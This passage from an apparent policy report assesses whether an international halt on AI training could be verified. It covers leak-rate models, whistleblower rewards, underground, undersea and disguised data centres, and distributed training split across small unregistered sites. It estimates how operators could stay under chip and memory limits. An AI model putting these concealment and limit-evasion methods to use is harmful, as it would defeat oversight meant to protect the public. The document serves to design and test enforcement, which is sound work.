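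MIRI suggests placing auditors inside companies that used to do AI research, to check that the staff have moved to permitted work such as building products on existing models. The American nuclear industry provides a precedent, with two resident government inspectors at each power plant. Auditors would see only declared employers, but they would know who had left and could ask where they went.

The auditors would also help enforce the ban on research that makes training more efficient. According to MIRI, early work suggests that researchers developed about two-thirds of recent algorithmic innovations using less computing power than 16 H100s provide, so limits on chips would not have prevented that work. The ban therefore depends largely on watching people.

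Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies between their accounts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats interviews, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence as three of its six layers of verification. All three could start with little preparation, unlike methods that need new hardware, but the paper rates the effectiveness of each as unclear. Interviews fail if people lie well, and whistleblower programmes fail if accomplices are few or loyal. The paper considers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, so a run at MIRI's ceiling would be smaller than any of these.

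Intelligence agencies can intercept communications, break into computer networks and recruit insiders, all without the other state's permission. A project with 15 researchers in one building gives them much less to intercept than a large company does. Agencies may also be unable to show other governments what they have found without exposing the source. Human sources can also pass on false information, sometimes by design. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, testimony to the US Congress from 2014, describes how, after President Nixon ended the US offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969, American agencies used a double agent to tell Moscow that it was continuing in secret.

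### When AI systems do the research

In its case for watching people, MIRI assumes that people do most AI research. It concedes that verification would be harder if AI systems took over that work, and gives this as a main reason to reach an agreement soon. By late 2026, AI systems were already writing most of the code at the leading companies and doing a growing share of the research.

If AI agents replaced two-thirds of a covert project's researchers and engineers, the smallest site in the table would need 40 people instead of 50, and the largest would need 900 instead of 1,000. The chance that somebody talks would fall by a fifth at most, because AI agents cannot yet do much of the work of electricians, technicians and guards. But the smallest site would need five researchers instead of 15, and they might not need to be especially good. Automating research therefore weakens monitoring that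 starts with a list of experts much more than it weakens monitoring that relies on informants.

The agents also need chips. An operator could run them on its own chips, leaving fewer for training, or rent chips from a company that might notice what the agents were doing. A cluster of 325 chips has little computing power to spare, so this constraint matters most for small clusters, which are the hardest to find by other means.

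### A model of leaks

If each person has the same small chance of revealing a secret each year, and one leak is enough to expose it, then

chance of exposure = 1 − exp(−N p t)

where N is the number of people who know, p is the yearly chance that any one of them leaks, and t is the time in years. N p t is the number of leaks to expect in that time. The model assumes that people decide independently, and that a secret does not become safer or more fragile with age.

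The best-known estimate of p comes from Grimes (2016), *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, which set out to show that large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would soon have come to light. Grimes used three secrets that were exposed: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and misleading forensic work at the FBI. For each, Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time the secret came out, and solved for p.

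| Case | People | Years until exposure | Yearly leak rate per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes deliberately used the highest plausible number of people, which gives the lowest value of p. The 30,000 figure is the entire staff of the National Security Agency. The next table applies Grimes's lowest and highest rates, and a rate of 1 in 1,000, to the three facility sizes over two years, which would be enough time for construction and a training run.

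| Yearly leak rate per person | 50 people | 200 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 in a million | 0.04% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 245 in a million | 2% | 9% | 39% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 33% | 86% |

Grimes's own formula caps the rate at one leak a year, so it would give 72% instead of 86% in the last cell. The two versions give nearly the same results when leaks are rare.

*Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016), a comment by nmrqip on the journal's website, showed that Grimes's equations were wrong when the number of conspirators changes over time. Grimes published a *Correction* five weeks after the paper. The equation for a constant number, which is the one used here, was right. Another reader objected that three cases whose results differ sixtyfold cannot support a general value of p. The journal's editor replied that three estimates were better than none, which is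 fair as long as nobody relies on the lowest one.

The philosopher Kurtis Hagen, in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), found more fundamental problems. Grimes sampled only secrets that came out, and nobody can count the ones that didn't, which would make the true rate lower. But he also counted whole institutions instead of the people who were in a position to know, which would make it higher. For example, counting only the 28 FBI analysts who worked on hair comparison gives a rate of about 4 in 1,000, and at that rate even a project with 50 people has a 35% chance of exposure in two years. Twenty-eight is too few, though, because the man who exposed the scandal was not one of those analysts.

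The uncertainty about p is therefore larger than the difference between a small facility and a large one. A case more like a covert AI project might narrow that uncertainty.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and at about the same time began a large new programme to develop the weapons it had promised to give up. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an apparently civilian pharmaceutical organisation. University of Maryland slides (2013) list about 45 Biopreparat facilities, in addition to the military's own institutes.

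Security officers gave the staff different explanations depending on their clearance. They told most people that their institute did civilian work, which made up about 15% of what it did, and told others that the work was defensive. Only people with the highest clearance officially knew that the purpose was offensive. At Vector, a virus institute, that was 30 of the 4,200 staff. It is less clear how well this worked, since one leading Biopreparat scientist, Domaradski, remarked in effect that only an infant could have failed to understand what the work was for.

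Western governments did suspect that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme. After anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk in 1979, the State Department's *Intelligence Assessment* blamed an accident at a military site that analysts had long suspected of biological weapons research. American officials protested to Moscow six or seven times, and Moscow denied everything. But nobody outside knew how large the programme was until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Pasechnik described an effort ten times as large as British or American intelligence had estimated. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected in 1992 and supplied more detail.

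According to the Maryland slides, a state that faces no inspectors could cheat successfully for 18 years. Biopreparat employed between 1,000 and 2,000 experts on deadly pathogens. If 1,500 people understood the programme and the chance of exposure reached 50% after 18 years, the leak rate was about 26 in a million per person per year, six times Grimes's lowest estimate. Even at that rate, a 42 MW facility with 1,000 people has a 5% chance of exposure in two years, and a 0.4 MW facility with 50 people has a 0.3% chance. If Biopreparat's rate had been 1 in 1,000, somebody would probably have talked within the first year.

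One case is not enough to estimate the rate to within a factor of ten, and there may have been earlier informants the public never learned about. Biopreparat's staff also had little opportunity to talk. The convention had no inspectors they could approach, few Soviet scientists could travel, and each institute had two KGB departments to guard its secrets. A modern state that joined a halt would probably find its AI researchers harder to control, since many have worked abroad.

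The military half of the programme kept its secrets much better. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that none of the officers and officials who ran it has ever spoken about it except to deny that it existed or that it was offensive. Almost everything outsiders know comes from Biopreparat's former employees. A government that staffed an AI project with soldiers might keep its secrets equally well.

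Exposure did not end the programme quickly either. Britain and the United States protested privately in May 1990, and their inspectors visited some of the sites in 1991, but the Soviet hosts lied about what the visitors were seeing. Boris Yeltsin did not order an end to the programme until April 1992. A 42 MW facility could have finished about ten 90-day training runs between Pasechnik's defection and Yeltsin's decree.

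### Paying informants

Governments can try to raise the leak rate. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* explains that the philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" when its members lose little and gain much by leaving it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, offers such a gain by giving informants a share of the penalties it collects. According to *Issue Brief*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, the scheme has helped generate more than $6 billion in penalties over the past decade.

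The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would create a similar scheme at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that enforces export controls. Informants would be protected against retaliation and would receive 10% to 30% of the penalties collected, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). The office of Senator Mark Warner, one of the bill's sponsors, announced in May 2026 that the Senate had passed it unanimously. A House committee approved a companion bill in April, but as of June the full House had not yet voted on the legislation.

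Lawfare describes a case in which TSMC made chips that ended up with Huawei, in breach of American rules. The authorities found out only after TechInsights, an outside research firm, examined a Huawei chip, and by then millions of chips had already gone to China. If there had been a reward, someone in the supply chain might have reported it sooner.

The reward could persuade someone working for a private smuggler to inform. If a company illegally shipped 325 H100s worth $10 million and paid a $10 million penalty, the informant would get $1 million to $3 million. That is decades of pay for most warehouse workers, and the informant could collect it without leaving the country.

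An employee of a secret state programme could not expect such a reward, because foreign governments do not pay fines to the US Commerce Department and there would be no penalty to share. Anyone who reported the project could face prison for treason and might have to flee, perhaps leaving a family behind. Reporting it to their own government would be useless if that government ran the project. Even in the FBI case, Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to superiors over about five years before the scandal became public.

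A treaty could remove some of these obstacles by paying fixed rewards from a common fund and promising asylum to informants and their families. To give an even chance of exposing a 50-person facility within two years, these measures would have to raise each person's chance of talking to about 0.7% a year, which is 270 times the rate inferred from Biopreparat. For a 1,000-person facility, the chance would have to be 13 times the Biopreparat rate.

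## Do concealment and splitting a run across sites defeat detection?

The staff of a hidden facility may keep quiet, and its operator may also try to suppress its physical signs. Almost no published tests of detection methods have involved an operator who does this, so estimates of how well concealment works are mostly judgement. In one such estimate, Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites and aircraft to find sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, and electricity records to find sites of 100,000, if the operator makes no effort to hide. If the operator does try to hide, they rate all three methods as only partly effective at 100,000 and ineffective at 10,000 and below.

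A cluster of 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If the ratings are right, searching for buildings could enforce only the highest ceilings anyone has proposed, such as Aguirre's 10^27. Koopmanschap and Barten say their estimates for concealed sites are very uncertain, but they still think hiding 100,000 chips would be difficult. Part of the difficulty is that an operator can change what the cooling equipment looks like and where the heat comes out, but not how much heat the chips produce.

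### Disguised buildings

Teague and colleagues think a data centre would be easiest to hide in what looks like an ordinary industrial building. The hardware can arrive in normal shipments, workers are expected there, and there is little unusual construction to notice.

Inspectors could still compare a factory's power use with its output, as they could with a smelter's. A data centre receives and ships little once its hardware is installed, so counting lorries for a few months might expose one disguised as a factory. The test is much weaker at 0.4 MW, because a telephone exchange can use that much power without shipping anything.

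*Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that data centres contain many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' records could also reveal an undeclared site. This seems most useful for large orders, since a very small facility can use ordinary shop cooling units.

A declared data centre could also contain an undeclared cluster. The site already has the power supply, cooling and staff, and a 0.4 MW cluster would add only 0.4% to the load of a 100 MW site, which an outside observer would not notice. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks for a similar problem by comparing nuclear plants with the designs their owners have declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes the same check for data centres, to find hidden rooms. The check requires access to the building, so it cannot help with undeclared sites.

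### What an underground site still shows

Putting a facility underground hides the building, but digging, bringing in electricity and removing heat can all leave signs. *Characterization of Underground Facilities* (Abarbanel, Cornwall and colleagues, 1999) reviews these signs for JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence. It mainly covers how to work out what known sites are for, which is easier than finding unknown ones.

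Satellite images can show heaps of excavated rock, tunnel mouths and new roads. Radar satellites can also measure small ground movements by comparing images from different dates. At Willington Quay in England, engineers dug a tunnel 4.25 metres wide through clay, about 13 metres down. The surface above it had sunk 2.2 centimetres after 23 days and 8 centimetres after 504 days. Abarbanel and colleagues considered movements of that size detectable by radar. A deep chamber in hard rock would probably disturb the surface much less.

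The amount of rock excavated depends on the size of the facility. If a 10 MW site needs 2,000 square metres of floor, as Clymer's data suggest, digging a chamber five metres high would produce about 27,000 tonnes of rock, or 1,100 loads for a 25-tonne lorry. A 0.4 MW cluster might need a chamber of 600 cubic metres, which would produce about 65 loads, as much as builders remove for a large basement.

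An operator that uses an existing mine or bunker has little to dig. Several companies already run data centres in such places. Data Center Richness, an industry newsletter, describes Pionen, which the Swedish internet company Bahnhof operates in an old bunker in the rock about 30 metres below Stockholm, with diesel engines for backup power. Pionen is a commercial site whose owner publishes photographs of it, but a covert operator could also use an old bunker, so analysts cannot count on seeing a large excavation.

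Heat is harder to avoid. If fans remove it by blowing air through the site, and the air leaves 15°C warmer than it entered, a 10 MW facility needs about 550 cubic metres of air a second. At a brisk 10 metres per second, that requires a shaft more than eight metres across, or several smaller ones. A 0.4 MW facility needs one about 1.7 metres across, which would look like the vent of an underground car park.

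Hot exhaust also makes the view behind it shimmer. Abarbanel and colleagues calculated that an observer three kilometres away, with a lens only six centimetres wide, could easily see the shimmer from a vent whose air was 30°C warmer than its surroundings. The effect depends on a distant background behind the vent, so a satellite looking straight down at ground a few metres below the hot air would see almost nothing. The observer has to be on the ground, within a few kilometres of a vent that is already suspected.

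Inspectors may do better to start by looking for power lines. Developers told the JASON group that airborne magnetic sensors could detect them up to 40 kilometres away, or buried up to 100 metres deep. Inspectors would then have to work out which lines led to a hidden site. Vibration sensors on the ground can pick up machinery, but mostly from within a kilometre. In one test, a laser instrument measured the ground shaking above a tunnel-boring machine drawing 1 MW at a depth of 50 metres. The fans and pumps of a finished facility would be much quieter.

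The group's review is old and some of its methods have surely improved, but the basic problem seems to remain. *Geophysical Signatures for Underground Structures*, an undated project summary from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, says that current detection relies on "random tips and human intelligence". In September 2026, the American Society for Nondestructive Testing reported that the laboratory had detected a test tunnel by sending sound upwards from boreholes. This method could help an inspector who has permission to drill, but a state could not use it to search a foreign country.

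The Korean border shows how badly a search can go even with good access. South Korea and the United States have looked for North Korean tunnels under the demilitarised zone since 1974, with hundreds of people and a fleet of drilling rigs. They found four in the first 16 years, mainly thanks to defectors, North Korean mistakes and luck. Defectors said that North Korea had completed about a dozen by the 1970s, so the searchers may have missed two-thirds of them in a strip of land only about four kilometres wide. An infiltration tunnel needs hardly any power and gives off almost no heat, so it is harder to find than a large data centre. A cluster of a few hundred chips would be easier to find than a tunnel but harder than a large data centre.

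Finding a tunnel is not enough to establish what it is for. Iran built its Fordow uranium enrichment plant in tunnels on a military base near Qom, and commercial satellite images showed tunnel entrances there in 2004 and 2005. Brannan (2009), in *Qom Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Site in Iran May Have Been Re-purposed*, concluded that the site began as one of many military tunnel sites across the country, and that Iran's atomic energy organisation took it over after March 2005. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American non-proliferation group, published that analysis, but its head, David Albright, later said that Fordow was part of Iran's nuclear weapons programme from the early 2000s, according to KVIA, a Texan television station. The images of the tunnel entrances were consistent with both accounts.

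Images were more useful for following the work. Brannan dated the start of the plant using a picture from June 2006 that showed no construction and one from June 2007 that did. By 2009 a large support building stood outside, and workers were digging what was probably a ventilation shaft. According to Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed*, Iran had not installed any centrifuges when IAEA inspectors first visited. The long construction period gave other governments time to react, but an operator could probably install a few racks of chips in a finished tunnel within weeks.

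### Under the sea

Some people worry that a state could put its chips on the seabed, where cold water would remove the heat and satellites could not photograph them. Teague and colleagues studied how this might work for 100,000 H100-equivalents, which they expect to draw 150 to 200 MW. No underwater data center is close to that size. From 2018 to 2020, Microsoft ran 864 servers in a sealed steel capsule off Orkney that drew 240 kW. A Chinese company, Highlander, runs commercial capsules off Hainan.

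The chips would warm the sea, but probably not enough for a thermal satellite to detect. The warming depends on how much water flows past each second, which is the current's speed multiplied by the width and depth of the layer that absorbs the heat. Teague and colleagues consider a case that favours detection, in which 200 MW goes into a layer 100 metres wide and 10 metres deep. At a current speed of 0.17 metres per second, 170 cubic metres of water pass each second. Warming a cubic metre of seawater by 1°C takes about four million joules, so the water warms by about 0.3°C.

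The surface temperature of the sea varies naturally by 0.3 to 0.5°C even in relatively stable regions, and coastal currents usually flow well above 0.17 metres per second, so ordinary variation would mostly hide the warm patch. Because a facility heats the same spot all the time, averaging many images might still reveal a patch that no single image could show, though clouds and the coarse pixels of suitable satellites would limit how much this helps. SatVu's camera is sharper, but it records a different infrared band from the ones scientists use to measure sea temperature accurately.

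In calm water, such as a lake or sheltered inlet, the same method gives a larger rise of about 0.7°C for 150 MW, or 2.4°C in summer if only the top ten metres mix. Thermal satellites could therefore rule out very large facilities in some places. A 10 MW site would warm the same water by only 0.05 to 0.16°C, less than the natural variation in the open sea.

Underwater microphones (hydrophones) do a little better. Transformers hum at twice the frequency of the electricity supply, 100 or 120 cycles per second, and Teague and colleagues estimate that a hydrophone could pick up the hum from 5 to 20 kilometres away. Their figure for the loudness could be off by 15 decibels either way, so the range is rough. A country's territorial sea extends 22 kilometres from its coast, so another state would usually have to place its sensors inside those waters. The old American network for tracking Soviet submarines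 could detect sounds from much further away, but it relied on a deep layer of the ocean that carries sound over long distances, and existing underwater data centres are in shallow coastal water.

Hearing the hum would not prove much either, because ships, pumping stations and wind farms make the same noise, and a single offshore wind turbine is probably louder than the whole data centre. Confirming that a data centre was there would require something like an underwater drone with sonar, which the other state might detect. Teague and colleagues suggest that a treaty could provide for regular drone surveys or shared hydrophones on the seabed, and a state that refused would attract suspicion.

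Ships and shipyards may be better places to look for signs of a covert undersea site. Only about 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the heavy power cables that a large site would need. These ships carry transponders that report their position, and radar satellites can find ships that have switched theirs off. The site's steel capsules would probably come from one of the 20 to 30 shipyards able to make large pressure vessels, and analysts already use satellite images to follow work at such yards. These methods would fail if the state laid its cables before the agreement began, or if the work looked like an ordinary commercial project.

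Repairs would give inspectors more chances to detect an underwater site. At the failure rate that Meta reported for its 16,384 chips, a run on 100,000 would be interrupted about every half hour. Many of these interruptions involve a loose or dirty network connection, which a technician on land fixes by hand. Fewer than 1% of Microsoft's servers failed in two years underwater, about an eighth of the rate on land, but they contained no AI chips and did not have to work together as one cluster. A state could install many spare connections, at great expense, or keep sending ships to the site.

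Teague and colleagues conclude that the seabed is a much harder option than an underground site or a disguised building, and would make sense only for a state that cared far more about secrecy than cost. That seems right for the size they studied. Their objections apply less to small clusters, since Microsoft's single capsule drew more than half the power needed for a 90-day training run of 10^24 FLOP. But a cluster that small is easy to hide on land, so an operator would have little reason to put it in the sea.

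### Training one model at many small sites

An operator can also avoid a conspicuous building by splitting the training run across several sites. In ordinary training, thousands of chips exchange results continually over very fast links. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, then sends the others a compressed summary of its changes, which they average. Fast home internet can carry these summaries.

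MIRI's draft already bans splitting a large run across small unregistered sites, because it counts chips that share a task as one cluster. The ban is hard to enforce, though, because an unregistered site with 16 H100s is legal by itself. If inspectors found one, its owner could deny that it was part of a larger cluster.

Rahman, who works at MIRI, built a simulator to estimate how large a run such sites could complete in about two years, using scaling behaviour from published experiments. Rahman assumes the authorities are actively looking. The table shows the results for sites small enough to escape MIRI's registration rule, alongside the largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, which used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

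| Size of run | Sites | Hardware cost | Computation that would give an equally good model in one data centre | Size relative to Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2 times |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 21 times |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 4,700 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 208 times |

Rahman concludes that distributed runs could exceed every existing or proposed limit. But the published costs stop at 10^26, so they do not show that such runs could exceed the 10^27 ceilings of Aguirre and *A Narrow Path*. Going from 10^25 to 10^26 multiplies the computation by ten and the price by more than 120.

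The fourth column matters because larger runs waste a lot of computation. The copies of the model at different sites drift apart, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. Small sites also have too little memory for a large model, so the operator trains a small model for far longer than is efficient. Rahman estimates that an operator who spent $3.8 billion to break a limit of 10^26 would get a model about as good as one from an efficient run of 2 × 10^25. Rahman thinks this measure is too harsh when the excess training is modest, since developers often train small models for longer on purpose to make them cheaper to use, but at 10^26 the excess is fiftyfold.

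The estimates are most reliable for small runs. A run of 10^24 is twice as large as one researchers have already completed. The estimate for 10^26 extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 sites and models of at most 16 billion parameters to thousands of sites and much larger models. One pessimistic assumption about compression would cut the quality-adjusted result almost in half at 2,000 sites. Rahman also assumes that the operator has tens of trillions of words or word fragments of fresh training data, more than anyone has collected from the open web. However, Covenant-72B compressed its messages far more than the simulator allowed for, with almost no loss of quality, and Rahman had to revise the simulator in the operator's favour.

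### Which countermeasures help

Rahman rates six countermeasures against private groups and against states, and also considers the burden on everybody else.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
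| Memory limit for unregistered sites | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

MIRI's original rule counted only computing speed, but some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. A site full of them could stay under the speed limit and still hold a much larger model than 16 H100s could, which would reduce the waste from distributed training. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes an amendment that would also require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

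Under the amended rule, the largest model that fits at one unregistered site falls from about 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. An operator can accept a smaller model or split a large one across several sites, but either choice wastes computation. Rahman estimates that the operator would need five times as many sites, each with fewer chips, for a model of the same quality. Ordinary research workstations and single servers would stay well under the limit, as would computers for rendering graphics, which use a different type of memory.

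MIRI's April 2026 post says the amendment nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model, while Rahman's May paper says it raises the cost of a 10^25 run by roughly 50%. The estimates may differ because they refer to runs of different sizes, but neither source explains the gap. The paper's figure is probably the better one to use because it refers to a definite size of run. Even a doubling, from $31 million to $62 million, would not deter a government.

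The amendment leaves a serious gap at 10^24 FLOP, where MIRI's own ban begins. Rahman's cheapest way to reach that total already uses sites with exactly 1,280 gigabytes, so its cost stays at $1.6 million.

A chip registry makes distributed training harder to hide because splitting a run wastes computation, so the operator needs more unregistered chips. The 10^26 run would take about 75,000 chips, while Scher guesses that an inventory would miss at least 10,000. The 10^24 run would take 32, so an inventory of the chips that existed at the end of 2025 would have to be about 99.9998% complete to leave fewer than that unaccounted for.

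Future chips could include a stronger control that lets them exchange data at high speed only with an approved group of other chips. Rahman expects this to directly block exchanges between sites. Existing chips lack this control, and distributed training can mix chip types in one run, so an operator could add old, untracked chips to newer ones that the authorities know about.

Challenge inspections (visits at short notice) can help because evidence at one site may lead to the others. But training runs that use newer methods can continue after losing several sites. Rahman therefore recommends that inspectors identify as much of the network as they can and visit the sites at the same time, since raiding them one by one would warn the operator and leave the run going.

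Slower internet would make distributed training much more expensive. In Rahman's model, the hardware for a 10^25 run costs $31 million if each site has a connection of 100 megabits per second, $119 million at 30, and $2.8 billion at 10. The average American connection downloads at 310 megabits per second and uploads at 57, so a speed cap low enough to matter would cut off a large part of ordinary internet use. No democratic government is therefore likely to adopt one, despite its high rating against private groups. A state could also exempt its own project from the cap.

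Scher and Thiergart suggest a much narrower version, which seems more practical. It would restrict the links between groups of chips at data centres that inspectors already monitor. A group of 128 chips, for example, could keep fast internal connections but have only a slow one to the outside. They expect the slow connection to carry enough data to answer users' questions with a finished model, since text takes up little space, but too little for the group to take part efficiently in a large training run. This would require small changes to existing equipment and no access to the owner's code. It would stop declared chips from quietly joining a hidden run, but it would not restrict chips at sites inspectors have not found.

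Watching internet traffic is the least promising detection method. Almost all traffic is encrypted, so an investigator could see only how much data moves and where it goes. Rahman calculates that a run above 10^25 needs less than 40 megabits per second at each site, below the average American household's upload speed. An operator can also vary and redirect the traffic. Rahman leaves open whether a better method exists, but thinks the problem favours the operator.

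### Splitting a run among rented chips

An operator who rented chips would not have to buy or hide any, but would have to deal with cloud companies. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) consider customers who divide a large run among several accounts or providers to keep each part under a reporting limit. They compare this to splitting a bank deposit to avoid money-laundering checks. An operator might run the parts one after another, run them at the same time and combine the results, or disguise training as another kind of work.

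Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses, for how long, and how much data goes in and out. Seferis and Fist argue that these records would reveal a split run if the companies verify customers' identities and report large jobs to each other or to a regulator. They analyzed possible schemes but did not test them on real customers. Their argument seems convincing for the largest runs. A hidden site owned by its operator produces no such records, so renting is probably worse for secrecy, as long as the cloud companies cooperate.

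Two of their assumptions fit a strict halt badly. The first is that fewer than ten providers can handle the runs in question. That is true at the frontier, but many small companies could rent out the few hundred H100s that a run of 10^24 FLOP needs. The second is that delaying an offender by three years is safe enough because the rest of the field will have moved on by then, which would not happen under a halt.

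### Would the number of sites expose the operation?

MIRI argues that a distributed run would be very hard to keep secret because the operator would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and could not be sure that nobody would report it. Tens of thousands is several times the 4,700 sites that Rahman's paper gives for a 10^26 run. The argument still works at 4,700 sites, but it depends entirely on the size of the run.

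A rough calculation shows how much. Suppose each site has a 1% chance per year that an outsider, such as a landlord, a burglar or a fire inspector, finds it and reports what is there. Suppose also that the project has 30 central staff and one technician for every two sites, any of whom may talk. The table gives the chances of exposure over a two-year run, using the leak rate inferred from Biopreparat and a much higher one.

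| Size of run | Sites | People | An outsider reports at least one site | Somebody leaks, at 26 in a million a year | Somebody leaks, at 1 in 1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | 31 | 4% | 0.2% | 6% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | 47 | 49% | 0.2% | 9% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,700 | 2,380 | Almost certain | 12% | 99% |

At 10^26, outsiders would report about 94 sites in two years, and a private company would also have to explain billions of dollars of spending. MIRI's reassurance is sound at that size for any private group and probably for most states. A state with Soviet-style discipline might still keep its staff from talking and could tell its police to ignore the reports.

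At 10^25 FLOP, detection is uncertain. There is an even chance that somebody reports a site, but the report would describe a room with 16 chips, which is legal. Inspectors would still have to connect it to the other 33 sites.

At 10^24, a covert run would need only two sites and few technicians, so staffing would no longer be a barrier to concealment. Each site would draw about 21 kilowatts, roughly as much as one of the smaller Malaysian bitcoin mines. Rahman says that the modelled networks would comfortably exceed the limits even in six months, but the two-site network would do only about a third of the necessary work in that time. The operator would need eight to ten sites to finish in six months, which a small, loyal team could still look after.

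MIRI could respond by lowering the registration limit further. If unregistered sites could have only four H100s, a two-year run of 10^24 FLOP would take at least eight sites instead of two. Many more laboratories and small companies would have to register, and inspectors would still be looking for about eight rooms, each using about 5 kilowatts.

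## What does the search for hidden nuclear plants and tests show?

Arms inspectors have faced shrinking targets before. Uranium enrichment plants make the explosive material for a bomb, and in 1945 one could cover 44 acres and employ 12,000 people. Twenty years later, engineers could have built one that fitted in a school cafeteria. Negotiators who wanted to ban nuclear tests had a similar problem, because a state could test a smaller bomb or muffle the blast. Detection improved too slowly to keep up with the shrinking enrichment plants, but instruments for detecting tests eventually caught up with the smaller and muffled blasts.

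### How enrichment plants shrank

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. Weapons makers want about 90% uranium-235. The two kinds are chemically identical, so engineers turn the uranium into a gas and separate the molecules by weight, which differs by about 1%. In gaseous diffusion, compressors push the gas through a porous membrane, which the lighter molecules pass through slightly more often. In a centrifuge, a rotor spins the gas at 50,000 revolutions per minute or more, and the heavier molecules gather near the wall.

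Diffusion and centrifuge plants both enrich uranium in many stages. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (Physics Today, 2008) explain that a diffusion stage multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 1.004, while a centrifuge stage multiplies it by 1.2 to 1.5. Enriching uranium from 0.7% to 90% uranium-235 multiplies the ratio by about 1,240, which takes at least 1,800 diffusion stages but only 30 to 40 stages of early centrifuges.

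Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU):

SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and natural uranium, and p, w and f are their shares of uranium-235. The IAEA treats 25 kg of highly enriched uranium as enough for a first bomb. If the product is 90% uranium-235 and the waste 0.3%, making 25 kg takes about 5.3 tonnes of natural uranium and 4,800 SWU. The table combines that result with the electricity per SWU from the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* and the heat figures from Physics Today.

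| | Gaseous diffusion | Gas centrifuge |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity per SWU | 2,500 kWh | 50 kWh |
| Electricity for one bomb's worth | 12 million kWh | 240,000 kWh |
| Average power, at one bomb a year | 1.4 MW | 27 kW |
| Power per square metre of plant | 10,000 watts | 160 watts |

The centrifuge plant needs about as much power as 21 H100s with their servers and cooling, or a fifteenth of what a 90-day training run at MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP needs. The National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* gives a similar figure of 300 kW for a plant that has about 10,000 machines on 10,000 square metres and makes enough material for ten bombs a year.

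Real diffusion plants drew far more than 1.4 MW, partly because a plant with so many stages is hard to build small. The wartime plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. Decades later, such plants were still easy to see from space. Dill (2015) found that a Chinese diffusion plant at Jinkouhe looked hot in Landsat's free thermal images, but would not expect a centrifuge plant to show up in them.

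### Kemp's case that small plants escape

The nuclear engineer Scott Kemp has argued for years that governments cannot count on finding centrifuge plants. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly every state could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or export-controlled materials. He and his colleagues studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. Kemp estimates that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that could supply one bomb a year, in a passage quoted in Milan (2025), *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*. The plant might cost as little as $20 million and could run on a single diesel generator.

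Such a plant also gives off very little. It can occupy an ordinary industrial building, and it uses about as much power per square metre as a restaurant. Most of its pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so a leak mostly lets air in rather than uranium out. Wood, Glaser and Kemp conclude that nobody could detect the escaping traces from more than a few kilometres away, so searchers would already need to know roughly where the plant is.

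A 1999 IAEA study, which the National Academies describe, estimated that a centrifuge plant making 25 kg of highly enriched uranium a year would release between 0.01 and 1 gram of it. Even if the plant released 1 gram, 26 air-sampling stations could cover only a tiny part of a million-square-kilometre area of the Middle East. A plant that extracts plutonium from reactor fuel is much easier to find, because it releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that is hard to trap. The same 26 stations would probably detect such a plant wherever in that area a state could plausibly build one.

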